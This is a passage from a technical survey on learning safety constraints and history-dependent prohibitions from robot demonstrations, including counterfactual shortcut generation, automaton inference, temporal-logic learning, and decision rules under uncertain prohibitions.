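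Transfer in the other direction can be harmless. A very agile robot can turn away or stop almost instantly, so its tube is nearly the same as the failure set. A less agile robot can use that constraint and calculate how early it needs to brake. A constraint transferred from a moderately agile robot can still make a less agile one too cautious, because the second robot will leave room to avoid the first robot's tube as well as the obstacle.

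Anwar and colleagues report that their constraints transferred to agents with different bodies. The two results are compatible because transfer works when the tube and the failure set nearly coincide. Qadri and colleagues point out that earlier studies commonly used agile systems, which hid the difference between the tube and the failure set.

Under the ideal conditions of the proof, a transferred constraint can be too strict but still forbids every failure state, because every tube contains the failure set. Qadri and colleagues suggest, as future work, separating the rule from the robot's limitations by collecting demonstrations from robots that move differently, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. They also suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on how the robot moves. The events of a task automaton could be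 such features, since a rule about the event lava can't depend on speed or braking distance.

For some purposes, the tube is more useful than the rule. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use the tube to build safety filters, which change a controller's commands as little as possible while keeping the system out of danger. They assume that the expert follows a known controller except when safety requires something else, and they use the learned constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe. In four simulated settings, including a car and a quadrotor, their filters outperformed two existing methods and performed nearly as well as filters trained with the true labels. If an expert departs from the known controller for any other reason, the filter will treat some safe states as dangerous,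 just as a learner can mistake a habitual detour for a prohibition.

### Generating the declined shortcuts

Zhang and colleagues, whose planners worked with learned maps of forbidden space in the earlier maze experiment, search for declined shortcuts without letting a robot try them. Their method learns from the expert's recorded movements how actions change the state, and uses this model to generate alternatives:

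1. Take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration.
2. Add random changes to the expert's actions, and use the learned model to predict where the new actions would lead.
3. Add up the predicted rewards, then add an estimate of the reward still obtainable from the final state.
4. Do the same for the expert's original actions, and keep each alternative with a higher total.
5. Train a neural network to treat the alternatives that it kept as forbidden.

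The estimate in step 3 matters because a short sequence can earn reward and still end in a bad state. For example, a robot that rushes towards a charger may gain reward for 24 steps and then reach a dead end.

A lemma shows when this reasoning is valid. Suppose the expert's trajectory is the best one the rules allow, the learned model is exact, and the estimate in step 3 correctly gives the best reward obtainable without breaking a rule. Then any alternative with a higher total must break a rule somewhere in its 24 steps. If it didn't, the robot could follow it for 24 steps, continue in the best permitted way, and earn more than the expert without breaking a rule, which contradicts the first assumption.

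Real experts and learned models don't meet these conditions exactly, so Zhang and colleagues compared the selected alternatives with the true rules on five simulated walking and running tasks. On three tasks, every alternative broke a rule at some point. On the other two, 92% and 95% of them did. Looking several steps ahead was essential when an action's effect took time to appear. In one task, where a robot had to stay in front of a certain position, none of the alternatives broke the rule at their first step, but 83% were breaking it at their last.

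The alternatives indicate which behaviour is suspicious, but not where the boundary lies. When Zhang and colleagues trained the network on these examples alone, it again learned the trivial answer and rejected every movement in a separate test set, although the true rules allowed 26% to 77% of them, depending on the task. On the running task, an agent using this network hardly moved, so it never broke the position rule.

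The full method therefore adds a second source of information, based on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the best solution to a constrained optimisation problem. If a small change to the expert's behaviour would increase the reward, the conditions require that some constraint blocks that change. The training objective penalises the network when its constraint doesn't explain the expert's choices in this way. It also penalises the network for forbidding what the expert did, or for placing the expert too far from the constraint's boundary.

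Training on the KKT conditions alone usually produced a rule that was too permissive. In a task where a four-legged robot had to walk under a speed limit, the true rule allowed 77% of the test movements. The network trained only on the KKT conditions allowed 99%, and the full method allowed 68%. Across the five tasks, the average error in the percentage of movements allowed was 53 percentage points with the generated alternatives alone, 23 with the KKT conditions alone, and 12 with both.

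On the maze maps described earlier, the full method had an average overlap of 0.707, against 0.425 for ICSDICE. Its advantage was greatest in the Disk maze (0.815 against 0.428) and smallest in the Wide maze (0.724 against 0.600). For this comparison, Zhang and colleagues marked the highest-scoring 15% of each map as forbidden. The overlap therefore measures how well each method located the region, but not whether it could estimate the region's size.

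The locomotion tasks were a harder test, with hidden rules about speed, joint movement or position. The table shows how many of the 1,000 steps in an episode broke the rule, averaged over ten training runs.

| Robot | Hidden rule | ICSDICE | Counterfactual method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | forward speed at most 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 | 96.8% |
| Four-legged | combined speed of four joints at most 1 | 82.3 | 15.3 | 81.4% |
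| One-legged hopper | foot angle at most 0.3 in either direction | 110.6 | 17.6 | 84.1% |
| Two-legged runner | position no further back than −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 | 34.6% |
| Two-legged walker | forward speed at most 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 | 56.3% |

The method reduced violations on every task and increased the average reward on the second and third. Violations fell most for the four-legged robot's speed limit and least for the runner's position rule. The walker still broke its speed limit in about 7% of steps. Results varied considerably between training runs, especially for the runner and the walker.

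The constraint learner used only safe expert data, whereas ICSDICE also used 200,000 recorded steps that could include violations. Zhang and colleagues still needed those steps to test the resulting behaviour. They filtered out the ones that the learned constraint forbade and trained the agents on the rest.

The method also requires a known reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with an ordinary neural network's estimate of it, violations rose from 54.3 to 133.5 steps per episode for the runner and from 15.3 to 89.4 for the four-legged robot with the joint-speed rule. Both robots then had more violations than with ICSDICE. Training the network to match both the true reward's value and how it changes with the robot's state and actions reduced violations on all five tasks, but an engineer who doesn't know the reward can't supply that information.

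In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues made the problem much easier by giving the learner the form of each rule and leaving one number unknown. From a single demonstration, it estimated the runner's position limit as −2.98; the true value was −3. For the four-legged robot, which had the same limit in this experiment, it estimated −2.05, which would forbid some permitted positions. A version of ICSDICE with the same information estimated −3.99, which would have let the robot go almost one unit past the limit.

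## Inferring prohibitions that depend on earlier events

A map of forbidden states can't express the drying rule, because each tile on it is either forbidden or allowed regardless of what happened earlier. Marking the charger as forbidden would make the task impossible, and leaving it unmarked would let the robot charge while wet.

A learner that can only produce maps may also fail to fit the demonstrations. Suppose a robot slips into the water four steps from a charger, and its operator takes it there in seven steps, by way of a drying tile. The direct route crosses only plain tiles that other operators' robots have crossed while dry. The method that Chou, Berenson and Ozay tested on the U-shaped region requires at least one forbidden cell on every shorter route that a demonstrator did not take. Here every cell on the shorter route is known to be safe, so no map fits the data. A maximum-entropy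 learner would still return a map, but it would have to treat the detour as noise.

Adding wetness to the state solves the problem by letting the learner forbid the pair "charger, wet". But this only works if someone already knows that wetness matters. The alternative is to make the whole history part of the state, but with four events, each grid position would then have about 1.4 million possible histories of up to ten events.

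### From forbidden tiles to rejected traces

The learner can still infer prohibitions from declined shortcuts if it compares whole automata instead of tiles. Each candidate automaton predicts how someone pursuing that task would behave. An automaton without the drying rule predicts that a wet robot will usually go straight to the charger. If demonstrators keep making the detour, that is evidence against this automaton, and the learner doesn't have to treat any tile as forbidden.

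A few slips can then provide strong evidence. Suppose a wet robot can only choose between the four-step route and the seven-step one, and the expert is noisy as defined earlier, with β = 1. Without a drying rule, the expert would take the longer route 4.7% of the time. Three slips that all end in a detour therefore favour the drying rule by about 9,400 to 1. Counting alone gave much weaker evidence from three slips because it did not account for the detour's extra steps.

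Prohibitions that depend on earlier events are hard to infer because infinitely many automata are possible. A learner also can't improve an automaton gradually, as it can a numerical reward, because each transition either exists or doesn't.

### Comparison with random behaviour

In the 2017 paper that introduced the grid world, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues score a candidate by how much more often the demonstrations satisfy it than random behaviour would. Let p be the share of the N demonstrations that satisfy the candidate, and q the probability that an agent choosing its actions at random would satisfy it. If p is less than q, the method discards the candidate. Otherwise the score is

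N × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The sum in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two success rates. If every demonstration satisfies the candidate, the score simplifies to N ln(1/q). The automaton that accepts everything has q = 1, so it scores zero however many demonstrations there are. A rule that random behaviour satisfies 10% of the time scores 11.5 after five demonstrations that all satisfy it, which corresponds to odds of 100,000 to 1 in its favour over the automaton that accepts everything.

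The score can tolerate a demonstrator's mistake. If one of the five demonstrations breaks a rule that random behaviour satisfies only 1% of the time, that rule still scores 15.9. Scobee and Sastry's method, by contrast, eliminates a constraint after a single violation.

Random behaviour is a crude baseline, however, because a random agent does not seek shortcuts. Among candidates that all the demonstrations satisfy, the one that random behaviour satisfies least often always scores highest. This is the size principle again, with random behaviour determining the weight of each trace. If all five robots had stayed dry, "never touch water" would have scored higher than the drying rule because it is stricter.

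The search uses the fact that a stricter rule can't be easier to satisfy by chance. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues arrange the candidates in a graph, with an arrow from one rule to another if the first implies the second. They work through the graph from the strictest rule to the most permissive. If a candidate satisfies no more demonstrations than one of the rules directly before it, it can't score higher than that rule, so the search skips computing q, which is slow.

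In the test, the robot already knew the goal and the lava rule, and it had to infer one more requirement from five demonstrations. A small grammar generated 930 candidates, including odd ones such as a rule that the robot should be wet before entering lava. The search computed q for 172 of them and selected the drying rule exactly. The result shows that successful demonstrations can be enough to find a prohibition that depends on earlier events, although the researchers had chosen a grammar that could generate it.

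Another weakness of the model behind the score is that it treats the wind as something the demonstrator could influence. It takes random trajectories and makes the successful ones more probable, which also makes lucky gusts more probable. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) replaced this model with one in which each action depends only on what has happened so far. A direct implementation would take time exponential in the length of the episode, but they reduced this to polynomial time with binary decision diagrams, which store a large set of possible episodes compactly by sharing their common parts.

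### Guessing which traces the demonstrator would reject

Demonstration Informed Specification Search (DISS), the algorithm in the 2021 paper by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, guesses labels for traces that nobody demonstrated and gives them to an ordinary automaton learner. This turns the difficult search for an automaton into a series of labelled-example problems that existing tools can solve, without requiring a list of candidate rules.

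DISS uses a planner to choose which traces to label. For any candidate automaton, the planner computes how a noisy expert trying to end in an accepting state would act, given the wind. The surprise of a demonstration is the negative logarithm of its probability under this plan. In the experiments, accepted traces have a value of 10 and rejected ones a value of 0, so without wind an accepted trace would be e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as probable as a rejected one.

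One round on the drying rule goes as follows.

1. The current automaton requires the robot to reach a charger and avoid lava. In the demonstration, the robot tries to move left, slips into the water, goes to a drying tile and then heads down towards a charger.
2. The planner finds that a wet robot could well have gone straight to the charger, so the move towards the drying tile is surprising.
3. For each point in the demonstration, DISS calculates whether the demonstration would become less surprising if leaving it there were worth more or less. The largest effect is at the turn towards the drying tile, and its sign shows that the current automaton values the alternatives too highly.
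4. DISS asks the planner for a complete path that leaves the demonstration at that point and that the current automaton accepts. One such path goes straight to the charger and has the trace "water, charger".
5. DISS reverses the label, so "water, charger" becomes a negative example.
6. A satisfiability solver lists the 20 smallest automata that fit all the labels so far, and DISS picks one at random, with a strong preference for small ones. If the labels also include the completed demonstration as a success, an automaton with the drying rule is among the simplest that fit.

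Suppose a wet robot has four equally available routes that finish in time, and only the demonstrated route passes a drying tile. Without the drying rule, all four have the same value, so the demonstrated route has a probability of 25%. Once the automaton rejects the other three, the demonstrated route's probability rises above 99.9%.

The guessed label provides the same near miss that an engineer would otherwise have to supply. DISS also avoids the main fault of the artificial failures in LATMOS and process mining, where almost any departure from the data counts as wrong. A dry robot has no reason to visit a drying tile, so the absence of "drying, charger" is unsurprising, and DISS is unlikely to label that trace.

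Some guesses will be wrong, so DISS doesn't commit to them. It gives each automaton an energy, which is the length of its description plus a measure of how surprising the demonstrations would be if that automaton described the task. An automaton with lower energy is more probable. DISS always accepts a new set of labels if it lowers the energy, sometimes accepts one that raises it, and returns to one of the better earlier sets every ten rounds.

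Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues ran two tests on the grid world. In the first, DISS received one unfinished demonstration, the goal and the lava rule, and found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. In the second, it received two complete demonstrations and no rules. One robot went directly to a charger, and the other slipped, dried off and charged. DISS learned the drying rule in both tests. In the second, it also learned a reject state. This took about 15 rounds because a learner biased toward small automata adds such a state only after many negative examples. Two comparison methods, one that tried automata in order of size and one that chose at random where to leave the demonstration, found less probable automata in the same number of rounds.

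The learned automata were still wrong about what may follow one type of tile, because on this map, with episodes of at most 15 steps, reaching that tile practically ended the episode. Some wrong automata had exactly the same energy as the correct one. The researchers conclude that, in general, if a hazard doesn't appear on a map, nobody can learn from demonstrations there that it is forbidden.

They also simplified the traces by deleting plain tiles and merging repeated events, so "water, water, charger" became "water, charger". This makes the search easier, but it would prevent the method from learning any prohibition that involves counting steps, such as the underwater vehicle's coral rule, which allows one step on coral but not two in a row.

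### Giving each prohibition its own automaton

A single automaton has to track the goal and every prohibition at once. If the episode continues after the first charge, for example, the automaton needs separate wet and dry states for robots that have charged and robots that haven't. The method of Lauffer and colleagues looks for several small automata whose intersection is the task, so it can give each rule its own automaton. In the grid world, the goal and the lava rule can each be represented by a two-state automaton, and the drying rule by a three-state one.

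The learning problem changes only slightly. Every automaton must accept every positive example, but each negative example needs only one automaton to reject it. If the automaton for the lava rule rejects "lava, charger", the one for the drying rule can ignore lava. The learner can then merge states within each automaton without losing a distinction that only another automaton needs.

A history-dependent prohibition also adds less description length when the automata are separate. DISS favours short descriptions, and Lauffer and colleagues give a formula for their length. In the version of the grid world where the episode continues after charging, the drying rule raises the length of a single automaton from about 21 to 64. With separate automata, it raises the total from about 17 to 34. Because this increase is smaller, DISS needs much less evidence from the demonstrations to infer the rule.

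Lauffer and colleagues recovered the grid-world task exactly by putting their learner inside DISS, whereas the single automaton from the 2021 paper still permitted a sequence that the task forbids. Both versions took about the same time and needed a similar number of guessed labels. This is one task on one map, so it doesn't establish how often separate automata preserve a rule that a single automaton would lose. Separate automata are also easier to check, because a person can look for a three-state machine that encodes the drying rule instead of tracing the rule through a larger machine.

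However, there is no longer a single smallest solution. Two automata with three states each and a pair with two and four states may both fit the examples, and neither pair is smaller in every respect. The algorithm returns one solution for each such combination of sizes, and someone has to choose among them. The user also has to specify in advance how many automata to look for.

The original method became slow as that number grew. In tests with ten examples and a ten-minute limit, it could handle up to 11 automata when each subtask involved two symbols and up to eight when each involved four. *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (2025) replaced the encoding that the method passes to the satisfiability solver. On 1,090 randomly generated problems with four symbols and six automata, the original tool solved 72 and ran out of memory on 978,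 while the new version solved 1,089. These were artificial tasks about the order of events, but the results suggest that the number of separate prohibitions need not be the bottleneck.

### Temporal logic from nearly optimal demonstrations

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, apply the argument from declined shortcuts to formulas and to robots that move continuously. As in their work on forbidden cells, they allow for imperfect demonstrators. A demonstration may cost up to 1 + δ times as much as the best permitted behaviour, for some known δ, so only behaviour that costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ must break a rule. The algorithm repeats three steps:

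1. Find a formula of the current length that accepts every demonstration and rejects every counterexample so far. If there is none, allow a longer formula.
2. Plan the cheapest behaviour that satisfies this formula.
3. If it is cheap enough that it must break a rule, add it as a counterexample and return to step 1. If no demonstration leads to a counterexample, stop.

For the operator who took seven steps instead of four, δ = 0.5 gives a threshold of 4.67 steps. The four-step direct route is shorter, so "water, charger" becomes a counterexample that the next formula has to reject. With δ = 0.8, the threshold is 3.89 steps, which the direct route exceeds, so the method can miss the drying rule.

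If δ is too low, the algorithm will treat permitted behaviour as forbidden, and if it is too high, the algorithm will miss real prohibitions. *Learning temporal logic formulas from suboptimal demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2021) estimates δ by having someone repeat the same task and fitting a statistical distribution to the costs. With 25 simulated repetitions, the estimate was 0.008, slightly above the true value of 0.007.

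Their simulated robot arm had to learn a prohibition much like the drying rule. The arm had to press a button on a faucet, grasp a cup and take it to a customer. It could hold its gripper at any angle before grasping the cup, but had to keep it nearly upright afterwards. The researchers recorded two human demonstrations in virtual reality and set δ to 0.7.

The first formula allowed the button and the cup in either order and, as printed, required the upright angle only once the arm had reached the customer. The planner found more efficient movements that satisfied this formula, and the algorithm used them as counterexamples. The second formula applied the angle rule from the moment the arm grasped the cup, and the third also had the right order. The algorithm had inferred a history-dependent prohibition from two successful demonstrations, neither of which showed a spill. It also left out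 a hand-off region that both demonstrations passed through, because passing through it made the movements no less efficient, so the algorithm didn't need a rule to explain it.

In another test, a simulated robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal, while avoiding obstacles. From one demonstration, the algorithm learned that the mug came before the coffee machine, but not that the coffee machine came before the goal. On that map, the best route was equally good with or without the second rule. On a second map, the demonstrator had to double back to the coffee machine before going to the goal. After that demonstration was added, the algorithm learned the correct formula.

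### What the guarantees cover

Chou and colleagues prove that their algorithm is conservative about where events occur, meaning that it never wrongly marks a state as certain. Suppose the formula and the cost function are known, but the exact boundaries of the water are not. The algorithm considers every boundary consistent with the demonstrations and marks a point as certainly water only if all of them include it. If the demonstrations are locally optimal, meaning that no small change would lower their cost without breaking a rule, the true boundary is one of those considered, so every point marked as certainly water is water. The same holds for points marked as certainly dry.

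A robot can use this guarantee by planning only through points whose status is certain. But the guarantee applies only when the formula's structure is already known, so it can't be used to confirm that a formula includes the drying rule.

A separate theorem covers the structure, assuming a planner that always finds a counterexample if one exists, locally optimal demonstrations and a true formula within the range the algorithm can express. Under these conditions, the algorithm returns a formula that makes the demonstrations optimal, and no shorter formula does. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this formula is the true one. On the first coffee map, the incomplete formula met the same standard as the correct one, and a robot that used it elsewhere could have gone to the goal before the coffee machine. The planner used for complex robots also doesn't meet the first assumption, because it can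 fail to find a better plan when one exists.

### The cost of the inference

These methods use other information in place of labelled violations. The main experiments all required a model of how the robot moves, and the table shows what else they used.

| Experiment | Demonstrations | Also supplied | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with random behaviour, grid world | 5 | events, goal, lava rule, 930 candidates | 95 seconds |
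| DISS, grid world | 1, unfinished | events, goal, lava rule | 353 seconds |
| DISS, grid world | 2 | events | 542 seconds |
| Temporal logic, robot arm | 2 | cost, approximate regions | three rounds of 30 minutes |
| Temporal logic, quadrotor | 4 | form of the cost and of the regions | 44 minutes |

An inaccurate model of the robot's movement can lead the learner to infer false prohibitions. Suppose a ledge blocks the direct path from the water to the charger, but the model treats the ledge as level ground. The operator's detour past the drying tile will look like a choice to avoid the direct path, and the learner may infer a drying rule that doesn't exist. An operator's habits can mislead these methods in the same way.

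The searches also grow quickly. DISS spends most of its time computing a new plan for each new automaton. Chou and colleagues report that their method can take unrealistically long to run for very long formulas. They propose a faster version that fixes how many times each operator may appear, but it is no longer guaranteed to find the shortest formula.

Finally, someone normally has to define the events. If the labelling function has no symbol for water, the two grid-world demonstrations have the traces "charger" and "drying, charger", and no automaton can represent the reason one robot made a detour. In the quadrotor example in the table, the learner had to locate the events itself. The quadrotor had to visit three regions around a building without hitting the building, and the learner knew only that there were four box-shaped regions. With one demonstration, the learner confused the name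 of the building with that of a region to visit, but with two or more it learned the correct formula.

### Learning the events as well

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers the events and the automaton together from differences in how an expert behaves in the same place. Suppose a robot stands on a plain tile between a charger and a drying tile. The expert sends it to the charger if it arrived dry and to the drying tile if it came through the water. Since the position is the same, the task must involve some memory, and the two histories must lead to different states of the reward machine. The learner can conclude this without knowing that water is an event.

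A satisfiability solver then searches for a label for every grid cell, and for transitions between machine states, so that the two histories in each such pair lead to different machine states. A second step finds rewards that explain the expert's behaviour, a problem that earlier work had already solved.

Shehab and colleagues prove that if the environment has |S| states and the machine has at most u, histories longer than |S|u² steps can't rule out any further candidates. When the true machine and a wrong candidate run side by side, there are at most |S|u² combinations of the robot's position and the two machines' states. A longer history must repeat one of these combinations, and cutting out the loop between the repeats leaves both machines in the same final states. Any conflict that appears in long histories therefore also appears in shorter ones.

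For a grid with 16 cells and a machine with four states, the limit is 256 steps. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so there are far too many histories of 256 steps to examine them all. In the experiments, nine steps were enough, but in a task of patrolling four rooms in order, even nine steps produced 414 million pairs that the machine had to distinguish.

The researchers therefore ask for longer histories selectively. The algorithm first finds candidate machines that fit short histories. It then samples these candidates and looks for two longer histories that lead to the same state in about half of the sample and to different states in the rest, and it checks whether the expert would act differently after them. If so, one query eliminates about half of the sampled candidates. L*LM selected queries in a similar way, but it needed a language model to judge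 whether a trace was acceptable, whereas here the expert only has to show what to do next.

On the patrol task, this reduced the number of pairs from 414 million to 292,000 and halved the running time to about an hour. With 200 sampled candidates, 29 of 30 trials reached the correct machine by a length of 13 steps. Random queries still left an average of 378 candidates, compared with 36 versions of the correct machine that differed only in the names of states and events.

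In a second task, a robot had to carry items from a pickup point to a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. Nobody told the learner that the zone existed, yet it gave the four dangerous cells their own label. With 100 sampled candidates, the selective method found the correct machine in all 15 trials by a length of 12 steps.

This success required more than successful demonstrations, because Shehab and colleagues assume that the learner can look up the expert's action probabilities after any history, including one that passes through the danger zone. The solver can separate dangerous cells from ordinary ones only because the expert behaves differently after entering them. Successful demonstrations would reveal that the task depends on having been in water, since they would show how a wet robot behaves before it charges, but they would never show what the expert does after touching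 lava.

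## Choosing actions when a prohibition is uncertain

Sometimes we can't tell from the demonstrations whether something is forbidden. Suppose the trip to the charger took ten steps across a certain patch of floor and six by other routes. Nobody had a reason to cross the patch, so five demonstrations that avoid it favour a prohibition by only 1.03 to 1 under the maximum-entropy model described earlier. Then somebody moves the charger, and the shortest path now crosses the patch. Going around it takes two extra steps.

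Let p be the probability that the patch is forbidden, h the harm of crossing it if it is, and c the cost of the detour, with h and c in the same unit. Crossing has an expected cost of p × h, so the robot should go around if

p × h > c.

Suppose the harm is as bad as 1,000 wasted steps.

| Probability before the demonstrations | Probability after them | Expected harm of crossing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
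| 1% | 1.03% | 10.3 steps | go around |
| 0.1% | 0.103% | 1.03 steps | cross |

Two robots with the same data should therefore act differently if they had different prior probabilities, meaning those assigned before seeing any demonstrations. The break-even probability is 2/1,000, or 0.2%. A robot that starts at 0.1% would need about 115 clean demonstrations on the old map before it went around.

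The size of the harm matters just as much. If the harm is equivalent to 100 steps, both robots should cross, and if it is equivalent to 10,000, both should go around. Most of the methods covered so far infer whether something is forbidden, but not how bad a violation would be. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) infer constraints of varying severity from people's rankings of groups of demonstrations.

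The rule also changes if the robot will make the trip many times and can tell when it has done harm, because one crossing would then show whether the patch is prohibited. If the probability of a prohibition is 1%, trying the patch once loses about ten steps on average but saves an average of nearly two steps per trip, so the robot comes out ahead from the sixth trip. This reasoning fails if nobody would notice the harm, or if the harm would end the robot's working life. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that algorithms that learn by trial and error work only if no mistake is irreparable.

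### Where the prior could come from

An engineer could estimate the share of event types that are forbidden from similar earlier tasks, among other sources, but only from tasks whose rules are known. Every event in a successful demonstration is permitted, so counting only those events would always give a rate of zero.

Even a proper count may not justify crossing. If 20 earlier event types were all harmless, and the engineer started with no opinion about the rate of harmful types, the standard estimate of the chance that the next type is harmful is 1/22, or 4.5%. It takes about 500 harmless types to bring this estimate down to 0.2%.

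Methods that learn from several tasks use similar information less explicitly. Kim and colleagues infer one constraint from all the tasks together, which helps only if an expert in some task had a reason to cross the patch. *DIAL* (2025) transfers knowledge about risk from earlier tasks to new ones, using measures such as conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes. At a probability of 0.1%, the worst 1% of outcomes from crossing the patch average 100 steps of harm. A robot that decided by this measure would go around, although the expected harm is only one step.

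General knowledge is another source of information about prohibitions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a language model could supply a specification of harm, though perhaps an unreliable one. A language model's training data covers the danger of lava, but not the fact that the owner varnished the hallway this morning.

An engineer could also write a list of event types, with a probability and a harm for each. Hot surfaces might get 50% and 10,000 steps, and floor coverings 0.1% and 50 steps. A new event gets the numbers for its type, so the engineer doesn't have to foresee every event. The numbers can be rough, because an error changes what the robot does only if it crosses the break-even point.

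A learner that prefers small automata has a prior against prohibitions. In the method of Lauffer and colleagues, adding the drying rule lengthened the task description by about 17, even when each rule had its own automaton. If that length is in bits, the prior makes the rule about 131,000 times less probable than its absence. If breaking the rule does harm equivalent to 1,000 steps, the expected harm of charging while wet would then be less than a hundredth of a step. This prior may be sensible for choosing between explanations of the data, but it is a poor estimate of how often people have rules.

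### Repeating or combining what people did

The strictest rule permits only what somebody has demonstrated, so it needs no prior. An automaton with the smallest possible language comes close to this rule. Lindner, Chen and colleagues tested a version of it in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023). Their version stores the demonstrators' policies and, for each new goal, picks the one that earns the most reward.

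If the demonstrators were safe, this policy is safe as long as the environment stays the same. In small grid worlds, it remained safe when Lindner and colleagues changed the goals. It became unsafe when they removed the robot's 20% chance of taking a random action at each step, because the same instructions then led to different places. In a driving simulator, it also did badly when the demonstrators had only turned left or right at an intersection and the new goal was to go straight.

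Lindner and colleagues' own method, CoCoRL, also permits combinations of what people did. It describes each policy by its feature expectations, which are discounted averages of quantities such as time spent in water, and assumes that each rule limits a weighted sum of these features. If the feature expectations of two policies satisfy the limit, so does any weighted average of them. The method therefore permits every policy whose feature expectations are a weighted average of those in the demonstrations, which means they lie in the demonstrations' convex hull.

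For example, suppose one demonstrator spends four steps in water, another spends six on carpet, and a third touches neither. The method permits two steps in water and three on carpet, which is halfway between the first two. It doesn't permit four in water and six on carpet, because there might be a limit on the combined total.

Every policy in the hull is guaranteed to be safe. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set has this guarantee, because for any policy outside the hull, there are rewards and rules under which every demonstrator behaved optimally and that policy is unsafe. No demonstrator in the example crossed the patch, so every policy in the hull avoids it, and the robot goes around even if the detour is 500 steps long. Allowing the crossing requires a further assumption, such as a prior.

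The guarantee depends on accurate feature averages. With four features, two rules, 100 demonstrators and a discount factor of 0.9, the paper's formula gives a worst-case requirement of about 16,600 recorded runs from each demonstrator to keep every excess over a limit below 0.1 with 95% confidence. The features must also cover whatever the rules are about, so the method can follow the drying rule only if one of the features already counts charging while wet.

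In grid worlds that limited how often the agent could visit ten of the cells, CoCoRL consistently found safe policies across 100 random seeds, while none of the three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning did. In the driving simulator, CoCoRL used demonstrations of turns to learn to go straight, but it needed about 200 demonstrations to get high rewards. When its optimiser found no policy inside the safe set, the car stopped before the intersection and received no reward.

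### Keeping several possible rules in mind

A robot that keeps a probability for each possible rule can cross the patch in some cases and avoid it in others. In *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) infer a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single best guess. Their method can use partial trajectories and demonstrations by imperfect experts, and they report that it infers constraints more accurately and produces safer policies than earlier methods. A robot can use the inferred probabilities directly in the expected-harm rule.

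Bengio and colleagues prove a guarantee for this kind of reasoning. They assume that one of the possible theories is right, but that we don't know which. Relying on the most pessimistic theory would always be safe, but some theories are much less plausible than others. The method therefore finds the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted probability of harm, and uses that theory's prediction as an upper bound on the true risk.

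In the example, suppose one theory is that the patch is forbidden, so crossing it is certain to do harm. The other is that it is ordinary floor, where crossing has a 0.5% chance of harm because the robot might slip.

| Probability that the patch is forbidden | Product if forbidden | Product if ordinary | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.495% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4995% | 0.5% |

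A robot that accepts a risk of up to 1% would go around in the first case and cross in the second. If the patch is forbidden, the second bound is wrong. The theorem guarantees only that, for independent samples, the bound becomes correct after some finite number of observations. Here that would take about 265 clean demonstrations. The proof also assumes that the true theory has a prior above zero and that different theories predict different data. If demonstrators would never have gone near the patch, whether or not it was forbidden, further demonstrations wouldn't change the probabilities.

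*Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) applies the idea to temporal-logic formulas, so it can handle prohibitions that depend on earlier events. It combines the automata for all candidate formulas into one machine, which gives the robot its reward at the end of the task. The reward depends on which of four criteria the engineer chooses.

Suppose a wet robot assigns the drying rule a 1% probability. Drying off adds three steps, and the discount factor is 0.95 per step.

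| Criterion | What the reward counts | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | only the most probable formula | charges while wet |
| Maximum coverage | every formula equally | dries off |
| Minimum regret | every formula, weighted by its probability | charges while wet |
| Chance constrained, 5% risk | the most probable formulas, up to a total of 95% | charges while wet |

Shah, Li and Shah recommend minimum regret for formulas inferred from demonstrations, which has the robot dry off only if it gives the rule a probability above about 7%. This criterion scores every formula as 1 if the robot satisfies it and −1 if it doesn't, whether a violation would leave a damp footprint or destroy the battery. If the harm is equivalent to 1,000 steps, the expected-harm rule has the robot dry off at any probability above 0.3%.

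The choice of criterion doesn't matter when one course of action satisfies every candidate formula and takes little extra effort. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) gives the example of a robot setting a dinner table while unsure which of two formulas is correct. To satisfy both, it should place the plate, then the bowl, and leave the fork alone.

### Asking for a set level of confidence

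*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets the engineer choose a confidence level, such as 90%. The method then looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

The method estimates the fraction of people who would call a given trajectory safe if asked. It represents this fraction by a beta distribution, a standard distribution for unknown proportions. A neural network compares the trajectory with the demonstrations and outputs what amounts to a count of evidence for and against its safety. The method then uses a cautious estimate, which the true fraction should exceed with the chosen probability. The table shows this estimate when there is no evidence against the trajectory.

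| Pieces of evidence in favour | Estimate at 70% confidence | Estimate at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 55% | 32% |
| 5 | 82% | 68% |
| 50 | 98% | 96% |

More demonstrations therefore loosen the constraint, and a trajectory with no evidence either way gets a low score. Earlier methods used the average of the distribution, according to Subramanian and colleagues, but that average doesn't depend on the confidence the engineer chooses.

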